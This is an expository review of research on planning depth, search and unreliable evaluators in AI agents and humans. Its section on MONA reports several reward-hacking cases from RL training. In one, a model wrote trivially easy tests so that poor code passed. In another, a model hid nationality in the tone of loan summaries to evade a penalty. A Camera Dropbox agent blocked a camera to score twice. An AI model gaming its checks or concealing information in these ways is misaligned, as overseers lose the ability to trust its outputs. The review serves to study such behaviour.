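Because a beam of width k compares k² candidates, these limits correspond to widths of 1, 2 and 9.

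Dalal and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used widths from 1 to 4, where width 1 means writing a single answer with no selection. The two scorers were perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model, and a process reward model trained on mathematics.

| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
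|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen | Trained | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama | Trained | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | Trained | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

A better scorer clearly mattered more than a wider search. The evidence that perplexity made answers worse is weaker, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The experiment varied the breadth of the search but always allowed up to 24 steps, so it did not test whether a model with a poor scorer should search fewer steps ahead.

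### Why a noisy scorer can do worse than no scorer

The theory does not explain the losses. If every score has the same amount of random error, the right candidate is more likely than any other to score highest, so choosing the highest scorer can't do worse than a random draw from the same pool. Even with Δ/σ = 1 and 16 candidates, far beyond the predicted limit, the highest scorer is right 26 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random draw. Dalal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of picking a wrong candidate. At the predicted limit that bound reaches 100 per cent, which is consistent with any error rate and so doesn't show that search does harm.

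The formula also assumes that only one candidate is right, so every candidate added to the pool is wrong. In practice, a model that writes more candidates usually writes more right ones too. If half of all candidates are right and Δ equals the standard deviation of a right candidate's error, the outcome depends on whether the wrong candidates have larger errors than the right ones.

| Candidates compared | Right choice, equal errors | Right choice, errors three times as large for wrong candidates |
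|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 56% |
| 16 | 86% | 18% |

A larger pool helps even with a poor scorer if its errors are equally large on right and wrong candidates, but if they are larger on the wrong ones, the top-scoring candidate among sixteen is usually wrong, much as the Atari agents tended to choose unfamiliar actions when they searched. A scorer that consistently gives higher scores to a certain kind of wrong step would also cause losses. Perplexity may well do this, since predictable text scores better whether or not the reasoning is sound.

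Dalal and colleagues examined 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly at search width 1 but wrongly at width 4. The wrong answers consistently had better scores than the correct ones. This is weak evidence about what caused the errors, because a wider search is designed to pick high-scoring answers and the researchers had selected cases in which it went wrong.

They also suggest that developers compare width 2 with width 1 on a small set of questions, or look at the gap between the two best scores. In a biology test with Mistral, this gap was below 0.1 in 44 per cent of 2,770 selections, and in one case a wrong step scored 0.009 higher than a right one. Comparing widths is more reliable, because a small gap may only mean that the two best candidates are equally good, and a scorer with a strong bias could produce large gaps.

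### Reward-model overoptimization

Similar problems occur when developers train a model to raise its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised a language model against one of these, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

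d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally, and α and β depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Choosing the best of n answers, a relative of quantilization, also went past a peak, and it did so at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits some methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

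Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of human comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The gain stops growing once K passes roughly the logarithm of M. For the best of N answers, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 for N = 8,192, so the useful number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

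The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, which is too small a difference to choose between them. Both fit far better than a straight line. Returns diminish quickly under either curve. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

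The proof that such gains are achievable uses a reward model that scores each answer at its correct expected value given the data. Optimising harder against these scores can stop helping, but it cannot reduce the average true reward. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires a scorer whose estimates have not been corrected, as the Bayesian argument for correcting them would suggest.

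### Backtracking when a step-by-step verifier is wrong

Errors too small to matter at any one step can add up over a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c for a user who wants strings without a c. A verifier scores each partial string by the chance that a random continuation will avoid c. To choose the next letter, the program multiplies each letter's probability under the model by the score of the resulting string, then samples in proportion to these products.

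With an exact verifier, a and b each appear half the time. If the verifier instead overrates every string that ends in a by 10 per cent, the program picks a about 52.4 per cent of the time. The difference is barely noticeable over ten letters, but over 10,000 the program produces about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, whereas chance would usually shift the count by about 50. The error accumulates because the program applies it at every letter, even though no single score is off by more than 10 per cent.

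The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, can erase its last step as well as add a new one. It chooses at random, using these weights:

- for erasing the last step, the score of the current text;
- for adding a step, the model's probability of that step multiplied by the score of the longer text.

If the scores are exact, the weights for all possible additions add up to the weight for erasing, so the program moves backwards as often as forwards. If the verifier gives the current text a score of 0.8 but its continuations an average of only 0.2, the program moves back 80 per cent of the time. It therefore uses later scores to correct an earlier mistake. This helps even when the verifier's scores lag one step behind, because they can still show that the last step was bad, although they can't help choose the next one.

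Given enough moves, VGB produces complete answers in the right proportions even if its scores for partial answers are wrong, as long as it can score complete answers exactly. In tests with balanced brackets and Python test cases, it matched the intended distribution better than simpler sampling methods. It needs extra computation because it erases so much of what it writes, but it can keep a long answer from drifting without shortening the plan.

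### Planning tool calls one at a time or all at once

When a language model uses a database or a search engine, it has to predict what the tool will return. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling this. One agent chose a single tool call, read the result and then chose the next. The other wrote a complete plan before making any calls, and replanned the remaining steps only if a call failed.

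The study tested four language models on about 3,000 questions from five datasets, running each test three times. Planning one call at a time was more accurate in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and planning all at once was more accurate in the other 11. The difference exceeded 5 percentage points in only three cases. Gemini-3-Flash did better with complete plans on two datasets, by 15 and 17 points, and Qwen3 did better one call at a time on another, by 10 points. Complete plans usually needed between a third and half as many input tokens, the pieces of text the model reads.

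Questions that needed longer chains of calls were harder for both agents, usually to the same degree. Otani and colleagues then made the tools harder to use, for example by having searches return only the top result. Neither agent had a consistent advantage under these conditions, although frequent checking might be expected to help. On questions that combined several searches, Gemini-3-Flash lost 19 points when it planned one call at a time and 6.5 when it wrote complete plans. The step-by-step agent often got stuck, repeating an identical call at least once in 67 per cent of those questions, compared with 14 per cent for the agent with complete plans. Having to write out the rest of the plan may have led the model to try a different approach.

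These results are about how often an agent should check its plan, like the robot studies of how many movements to carry out before replanning. Neither agent scored simulated outcomes with an evaluator. The agent that made complete plans replanned when a tool call returned nothing, but it would not have replanned after a wrong but plausible result. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions over stable data, and expect that making one call at a time may still work better for exploratory tasks.

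### Shortening the training horizon when the objective is wrong

None of these methods helps if the objective itself omits something. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way by combining several steps that would not be enough on their own.

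Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. The training method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead uses only

immediate reward + overseer's approval

for each action. The overseer, which can be a person or another model, judges whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Training never rewards it for setting up a trick that pays off later. This limits the horizon of training, and a trained model may still think many steps ahead when it writes out its reasoning.

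Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in the two that used language models.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

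The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the rewritten version alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. In one example, it described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationality labels, that model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model showed no such drop and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

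The penalty did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

### How the horizon and the quality of approval interact

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for a double reward. In the researchers' released data, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5 per cent of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

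Farquhar and colleagues also varied the training horizon and added noise to the overseer's approval. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised a single step did the task properly, but with a long enough horizon it used the trick again. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which it did the task well without the trick. A flawed reward is therefore a reason to shorten the horizon, while unreliable approval is a reason to lengthen it, much as an unreliable evaluator is a reason to look further ahead when the simulator is exact.

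A longer horizon does not always increase the reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a simple case in which an agent that optimises over one step gets a total reward of 91, while one that optimises over two steps gets −91 because the path that looks best after two steps turns out badly later. For the same reason, they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out every trick of a given length. An agent might take the first step of a trick by accident because that step brings a high immediate reward.

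How the overseer forms its approval also matters. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed model finish each application and based approval on the resulting decision. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned. To avoid this, approval has to depend on whether an action looks sensible beforehand. An overseer who consults a very accurate forecast of the outcome could cause the same problem.

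### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

MONA keeps an agent from learning unexpected strategies, including good ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand the move would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In theory, the agent can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the value of following an expert's policy after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, and with ideal approval it is optimal.

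MONA also does not prevent harm that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The delivery robot would cross the flower bed unless the overseer noticed the flowers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking directly.

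They also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored many ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so there was no multi-step trick for MONA to prevent.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval in the grid task with a learned overseer, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence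 that a learned overseer is safe. Longer training could bring back either the intended behaviour or the cheating.

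## Whether people and trained models plan less when they are less sure

People spend less time planning when they know that the future is more random. It is less clear whether they also look fewer steps ahead. An unreliable first impression can also be a reason to think more. Language models often write out future moves and then choose as if they had not looked ahead. This could be because they have learned to discount distant predictions or because they are unable to use them.

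### Planning with unreliable information

*Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 300 people collected points by moving down a triangle of treasure chests, going left or right at each of seven steps. Every chest had a number from 1 to 9, and the whole triangle was visible from the start, so a good player would compare complete routes rather than just the next two chests.

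The researchers ran three versions with 100 people each, and told players how random each block of games would be. In the reliability version, some chests gave a random number of points whatever their label, and players knew how common these chests were but not which ones. In the volatility version, the labels were accurate, but chests further down could get new numbers after each step. In the controllability version, a player who pressed left sometimes went right. The first version made the reward estimates unreliable, and the other two made the future hard to predict.

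| Version | What is random | Range tested | Fall in thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether a label means anything | 0–100% | 47% |
| Volatility | Whether a later chest gets a new number at each step | 0–100% | 39% |
| Controllability | Whether the move goes the wrong way | 0–50% | 37% |

The last column compares the most random condition with the most predictable one, using the fitted trend for the time before a player's first move.

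Thinking less was reasonable because planning gained the players fewer points, although it would not have misled them. In the reliability version, if a share q of the chests are random, a chest labelled x is worth (1 − q)x + 5q on average. When three quarters of the chests are random, labels of 9 and 3 are worth 6 and 4.5. This is the Bayesian correction with k = 1 − q, so the best route is the same as when every label is accurate, but finding it gains only a quarter as many points. A player who finds planning tiring therefore has less reason to do it, but one who could plan without effort should plan as far as if every label were accurate.

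The players did not make this correction. The models that best predicted their choices treated the labels as certain. Even when every label was meaningless, players leaned towards the side with the higher numbers, although a player who calculated the true averages would have had no preference.

### Less effort without a shorter plan

A player who spends less time could be looking fewer steps ahead, or looking just as far but comparing the results less carefully. These are hard to tell apart because both make the player's choices follow the numbers on the board less closely.

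In an earlier analysis of the reliability and controllability tasks, *Uncertainty affects planning effort, but not plans* (Lei and Ma, 2024) found that estimated planning depth fell as the labels became less reliable. However, its models allowed only the number of steps or chests considered to vary with randomness, and a depth of zero meant choosing at random. If people's choices became noisier for any reason, such a model could fit them only by lowering that number.

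The 2026 analysis added an alternative. It gives the probability of going left, apart from occasional random lapses, as

1 / (1 + exp[−β(V_left − V_right)])

where V_left and V_right are the values the player assigns to the two sides, and β measures how sensitive the player is to the difference. One group of models kept β fixed and let the depth change with randomness, while another kept the depth fixed and let β change. The second group predicted choices better in all three versions. By the fitted trends, β fell to between 14 and 17 per cent of its original level. If β starts at 0.5, for example, a player picks a side that looks 4 points better 88 per cent of the time. With β at a sixth of that, the figure is 58 per cent.

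The best current reading is therefore that randomness made people less selective but left their planning depth much the same. Distance should have mattered most in the volatility version. With a 25 per cent chance of a new number at each step, the label on a chest five steps away has only a 32 per cent chance of going through four possible redraws unchanged. A careful planner would give such a label less weight, much as a lower discount factor does. But the depth-based models that Lei and colleagues compared either counted a row in full or ignored it, so they could have missed a gradual decline in the weight people gave to more distant rows.

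People do plan less deeply in some other situations. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, review an experiment in which players traced a path through disks that scrolled down a screen. Under this time pressure, players preferred to look less far ahead or update their plans less often, and kept their calculations precise. In *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments*, people planned only for the most likely outcomes, so they had to replan whenever something unlikely happened. They planned less deeply at the start when replanning costs were high, presumably because replacing a longer plan wastes more work.

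Lei and colleagues also cite a farming game in which players switched to crops with a shorter horizon after unexpected losses. That result is hard to interpret because the players had faced losses as well as uncertainty. The treasure-chest tasks avoid this problem because their surprises were as likely to be good as bad.

### When quick judgements are the unreliable part

The players could not have worked out which chests were random just by thinking. But thinking can help when someone is unsure of a quick judgement that a longer look would correct. Lei and colleagues expect people to put in more effort in such cases if it would reduce their uncertainty enough to be worthwhile.

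*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) presents a model of this called *plan-until-habit*. The agent gives each state a habitual value, which is the average of what it earned from there in the past. It also tracks how uncertain each of these values is, and it extends a branch only if the likely improvement in its decision is worth more than the time the extra step takes.

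Suppose a branch looks worse than the best one by d. If the standard deviation of its estimated value is σ, one more step should shift that estimate by an amount with standard deviation s = σ√(1 − γ²). It follows from their definition that the step is worth

s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s)Φ(−d/s)]

where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative probability, as before. For d = 1 and γ = 0.95, this comes to 0.01 if σ = 2, 0.25 if σ = 5 and 0.81 if σ = 10. If each step costs 0.1, an agent with fairly good habits stops and an agent with poor ones keeps going. This agrees with the h-step bound for exact world models.

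The same formula predicts that practice makes planning shallower, because habitual values become more accurate with experience. This matches the common finding that people and animals shift from deliberate to habitual behaviour as they repeat a task.

The model also explains why people stop following a branch after a large loss. In an experiment by other researchers, players had to choose two to eight moves in advance. They often dropped branches that began with a big penalty, even when later gains would have made up for it, and did so more often when the penalty was larger. Sezener and colleagues reproduced this pattern without a special rule for losses, because a large penalty leaves little chance that further thought will make the branch the best one. In their model, the depth limit for each branch depends on both how uncertain its value is and how likely it is to be the best.

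These results come from simulations with exact, deterministic world models, and Sezener and colleagues say that direct experiments are still needed to show whether people use such an algorithm. A study of online chess, described by Kuperwajs and colleagues, provides some indirect support. The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate, for each position in millions of games, how much a player would gain by searching instead of playing the move that looked best at first sight. Players tended to think longer when the gain was larger, and this tendency was greater among stronger players.

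That gain is also what a player loses by trusting a quick judgement, so chess players seem to think longer in positions where a simple evaluator would mislead them. However, the evidence measures thinking time, not planning depth, and Stockfish's initial evaluation of a position may differ from the player's.

Other models make similar predictions. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a Bayesian approach, which Kuperwajs and Wei Ji Ma helped develop, that treats planning as an internal search for information. The agent is uncertain about the value of each action, and it uses simulation to reduce that uncertainty where doing so is most likely to improve its choice. The approach does not yet specify the mental steps a person would take. Lei and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty may have opposite effects on how deeply people prefer to plan, which could explain why some experiments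 find short-sighted behaviour under uncertainty and others find greater effort.

### Practice and planning depth

In a game where positions rarely repeat, practice makes people look further ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns. The researchers could not observe planning directly, so they fitted a search program with a simple evaluator to each player's moves. The best-fitting search depth was between four and six moves, counting both players' moves.

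Thirty people played against a computer over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move and their playing strength by 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and estimated that slightly worse evaluation lowered playing strength by 7. Planning depth also increased among 1,000 users of a mobile version over their first 100 games.

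This appears to contradict the plan-until-habit model, but habits become reliable when the same situations recur, and four-in-a-row has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experienced players recognise important patterns more sharply, so they can judge more positions in the same time. If that is right, extra depth took them less time, and they could have planned deeper without becoming more confident in their judgement. The quality of that judgement did not improve in the laboratory.

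In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated planning depth increased with more time, by about 0.6 of a move from 5 to 20 seconds, but they did not win more often. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit.

The estimate of four to six moves is probably too high, because the fitted program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. Adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimate. The estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of such rules, so the increase is more reliable than the four-to-six figure.

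### Language models playing four-in-a-row

A language model's written reasoning is easier to inspect than a person's thoughts. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play 1,404 games of four-in-a-row, four for each pair of models. The full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, which yielded 9,696 records of how a model chose a move.

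The researchers used GPT-5 to turn each record into a search tree. The tree contained the first moves the model had considered, the opponent's replies it had mentioned to each, and so on. In a check on 140 records, the extracted tree had the same maximum depth as a human reader's tree in 98.6 per cent and matched it completely in 75 per cent. Most of the mismatches were small.

The models' maximum depth averaged 1.78 moves, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. The overall average is well below the estimate for people, but the comparison is rough because the models' figure comes from written text and the people's figure comes from a program fitted to their choices. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for this, depth did not help predict which models won.

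Chen and colleagues then asked how the trees influenced the choice of move. They fitted several formulas to the choices of 13 models, leaving out one that had produced too few usable trees. One formula scored the positions at the ends of the tree and passed the values back by minimax. Another scored only the board immediately after each first move. The second formula predicted choices better for every model. On turns where the two formulas made different predictions and one was correct, the second was correct 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

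A third formula could mix the two by multiplying the influence of the tree by a weight γ at each further level, so that γ = 0 ignored deeper moves and γ = 1 gave ordinary minimax. The best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general way of scoring the board, the weight was zero for ten models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. It is therefore too strong to say that those three ignore deeper moves, although even at 0.44 a position three moves ahead has only 19 per cent of the influence it would have in minimax.

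The full-tree formula may also fit poorly because the models' search trees were incomplete. In the 140 records that people checked, the models had considered 800 first moves but only 186 replies. On such a tree, minimax compares some first moves valued after the opponent's reply with others valued before it, and a sensible player might well avoid such an uneven comparison.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

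The deletion experiment is a more direct test, because it changes what the model can read before it chooses. Chen and colleagues took records from three models, removed selected paragraphs and had each model choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, since the model could otherwise copy the decision. Removing only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1 per cent of turns.

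The table shows how often the move changed when they also removed the discussion of the chosen move, and then restored parts of it.

| What the model could read about its chosen move | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Those, and paragraphs that mention only replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

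For comparison, the same deletions in the longest discussion of a rejected move changed the choice in no more than about 2 per cent of turns. The written reasoning therefore affects the move, but nearly all of the effect comes from the paragraphs about the first move itself.

The deeper reasoning could still have influenced the model's choice. A model may work through several replies and then write that a move looks strong. If that verdict mentions only the first move, it is among the restored paragraphs, and it could reflect the deeper reasoning. The experiment therefore shows only that a model can do without the details of its lookahead once it has written a verdict. The fitted formulas make it less likely that those details influenced the verdict, and together the two results are fairly good evidence that deeper moves matter little to these models in this game.

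### Doubt or inability

Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which could all be partly true. The models may be unable to keep track of a branching tree spread over a long text and pass values back through it. They may have learned a different method, such as reacting to obvious threats. Or they may have learned that their predictions of later positions are unreliable and that using them does more harm than good.

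Only the third explanation would make these models an example of agents that plan less because they are less sure. It is plausible, because a language model has to work out each future board from text and could easily misplace a piece. But a model that cannot use deeper positions and a model that has learned to discount them would choose the same moves, so a weight near zero is consistent with both. Distinguishing them would require measuring how often the imagined boards were wrong and whether a model gave them more weight when they were right, and Chen and colleagues measured neither.

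These models wrote out replies and counter-replies that hardly affected their choices, which counts slightly against learned doubt. An agent that expected nothing useful from looking ahead would save effort by not doing it. But Chen and colleagues point out that a language model is under little pressure to cut such reasoning, whereas every extra step takes people time and effort. The extra text is therefore weak evidence either way.

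The results also cover only one game. The other 13 models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the tree analysis leaves out the leading commercial models of the time. The 14 models with full records date from 2025 or earlier, and training methods have changed since, so current models may not be equally short-sighted.

### A network that paces before it acts

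A model can also plan without writing anything down. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a small network, with 1.29 million parameters, trained on a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The network passes its internal state from one step to the next, so it can continue a calculation while it moves.

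The researchers trained a linear formula to predict, from the network's internal activity, which way each box would move. The predictions were over 90 per cent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. To check that the network used this information, they edited its internal activity so that the formula predicted a different direction. The box then moved in the new direction 49 per cent of the time. In 82.5 per cent of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have got a box stuck, and the network avoided them.

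The plan became longer and more accurate as the network did more computation. Six extra thinking steps at the start of a level raised the network's success rate by 4.7 per cent. During these steps, it saw the same image and its moves had no effect. The benefit was larger on levels with long solutions. Without the extra steps, the network tended to push the first box onto a target too early on levels where this could block the rest. The success rate dropped slightly with more than 16 extra steps.

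The network also sometimes walked in a circle, although every step lowered its score by a tenth of a point. Its internal plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained a version that could stand still for a smaller penalty. This version replaced some of the circling with standing still, but the total time it spent on the two stayed the same. This suggests that the network circled to delay an irreversible move until its plan was better.

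How the network improves its plan is less clear. The researchers found no sign that it held several plans at once and compared their values, though they have low confidence in that conclusion. It may revise a single plan until it stops finding problems.

### Why thinking longer is a different adjustment

A Sokoban network that paces is responding to an unfinished calculation, though it may look like it is responding to its own uncertainty. The rules of the puzzle never change, and Taufeeque and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the network's value estimates. The extra computation also made the network's plans longer, so if pacing is a response to uncertainty, it leads to more planning.

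Suppose two agents are unsure about the same move. One needs a few more steps of calculation to work out whether a box will get stuck. The other has finished calculating but relies on an evaluator that overrates unfamiliar positions. Thinking longer helps the first agent but may lead the second to more positions that its evaluator overrates, as happened when Hallak and colleagues added search to trained Atari agents. Both agents might pause for equally long, so we can't tell from the length of a pause whether an agent can recognise a faulty evaluator.

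The amount of reasoning is also a poor measure of planning depth. Chen and colleagues ran one of their models, GPT-OSS-120B, at medium and high reasoning effort. With high effort, it produced larger trees and won more often. The extra effort more likely helped by adding breadth than depth, because across the models, success was correlated with the number of first moves considered, and the moves chosen depended little on the deeper parts of the tree.

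Chen and colleagues cite research on both overthinking and underthinking to support their view that language models are poor at matching the amount of reasoning to the problem. A developer could train a model to reason more briefly by penalizing each word. In four-in-a-row, that might remove the unused lookahead without changing many moves. The penalty would not by itself train the model to recognize when its evaluations are wrong, because it is the same whether they are accurate or not.

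## How the question could be tested

The idea that an agent should plan less far ahead when its value estimates are unreliable, and that it will, combines four claims:

- With a given evaluator, some limited depth leads to better choices than any greater depth.
- The agent changes its depth when the evaluator's reliability changes.
- It changes its depth in the right direction and by about the right amount.
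- It also adjusts correctly to kinds of error that it did not meet in training.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The Atari agents often played worse with search, but they had no way to choose their depth. The people in the treasure-chest tasks could choose how much to plan, but looking further ahead would not have misled them. One experiment could test all four claims if the researchers knew the true value of every position and controlled the evaluator's errors.

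### A game with known values

Nguyen and Ramanujan built their artificial games from the top down. They decided whether a position was a win before generating the positions that follow it, so they never had to search for its true value.

The same method works for a one-player game with points. Suppose the game lasts ten moves, with four options per move, and the player receives points only at the end. In every position, one option keeps the position's full value and the other three lose a random number of points. The evaluator returns the position's true value plus one of four kinds of error.

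| Kind of error | How the researchers create it | Expected effect of looking further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | A new random error for each position | Usually helps |
| Shared noise | One random error for all positions after the same first move | None |
| Off-distribution error | Positions that a practised player rarely reaches score too high, more so with each unfamiliar move | Harmful if they mostly follow bad first moves |
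| Wrong objective | The score is exact but omits a penalty on some final positions | None |

Independent errors favour deeper search in this game, as they can in minimax search, because the best of several noisy scores varies less than a single score. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best score has a standard deviation of 0.70 among four equally good positions and 0.54 among sixteen.

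A depth limit cannot help when noise is shared across a branch, or when the evaluator is exact but measures the wrong objective, because the program picks the same move at every depth. Shared noise raises or lowers the whole branch equally, and an exact evaluator finds the best move by its objective in one step.

The independent-noise condition should include errors drawn from a real evaluator as well as normally distributed noise. Nguyen and Ramanujan found that Stockfish's scores for won and lost positions did not follow a normal distribution, and they suggest that the shape of the error distribution may itself contribute to search pathology.

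The researchers also need to make the four conditions equally difficult at the start. *Predicting The Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree* (2013) offers a suitable measure, the rate of heuristic flaw, which reflects how often an evaluator scores a lost position at least as high as a won one. In the points game, the equivalent is how often the evaluator ranks a worse first move at least as high as a better one. Average error size would be a poor measure, because an error that affects all four moves equally doesn't change their ranking.

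World-model error should be controlled separately from evaluator error. The simulator could show the result of the wrong move 0, 5 or 10 per cent of the time, with each rate tested alongside each kind of evaluator error. The location of these mistakes matters as well as their number. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to different parts of a world model. In one task, when the noise was in a variable that indicated which goal was active, the agent succeeded in 197 of 240 attempts, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. The model's total error did not predict which attempts would fail. Researchers should therefore record whether each mistake changes the best first move.

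### Forcing every depth

In the first phase, a program makes every decision instead of an agent. It searches to a fixed depth between one and five, compares all four options at each step and plays the move with the highest score. Four sizes of error, five depths and 500 positions give 10,000 decisions for each kind of evaluator error with an exact simulator. The program scores about 2.7 million positions in total, which takes little computation.

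If the program finds the right move half the time, the standard error of each success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the researchers use separate positions for each depth, the difference between two depths has a standard error of 3.2 points, so they could easily miss a real difference of 3 points. Using the same 500 positions at every depth reduces this error. For example, it falls to 2.0 points if the program finds the right move at one depth but not the other in 20 per cent of positions, and neither depth has an overall advantage.

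Picking the best depth from these results brings back the optimizer's curse. If all five depths were equally good and each were tested on separate positions, the highest measured success rate would exceed the true rate by 2.6 points on average. The researchers should choose the best depth on one set of positions and measure its success on another.

The experiment needs some settings in which the best search depth changes. If the deepest search is best every time, an agent that always searches as deeply as possible will look as good as one that judges reliability well. This may happen, because *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in games, notes that search pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, is not frequent in practice.

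The invented figures below illustrate such a setting. The evaluator always has some independent noise, and the researchers add off-distribution error at four levels, starting at zero.

| Off-distribution error | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 66% | 71% | 75% | **78%** |
| Small | 58% | 62% | **64%** | 63% | 61% |
| Medium | 55% | **56%** | 53% | 50% | 47% |
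| Large | **50%** | 47% | 44% | 41% | 39% |

Nguyen and Ramanujan divide the success rate of a larger search by that of the smallest one and call the result a pathology index. A value below 1 means that the larger search succeeds less often. Here the index for depth five falls from 1.3 with no off-distribution error to 0.78 when that error is large.

### Letting the agent choose

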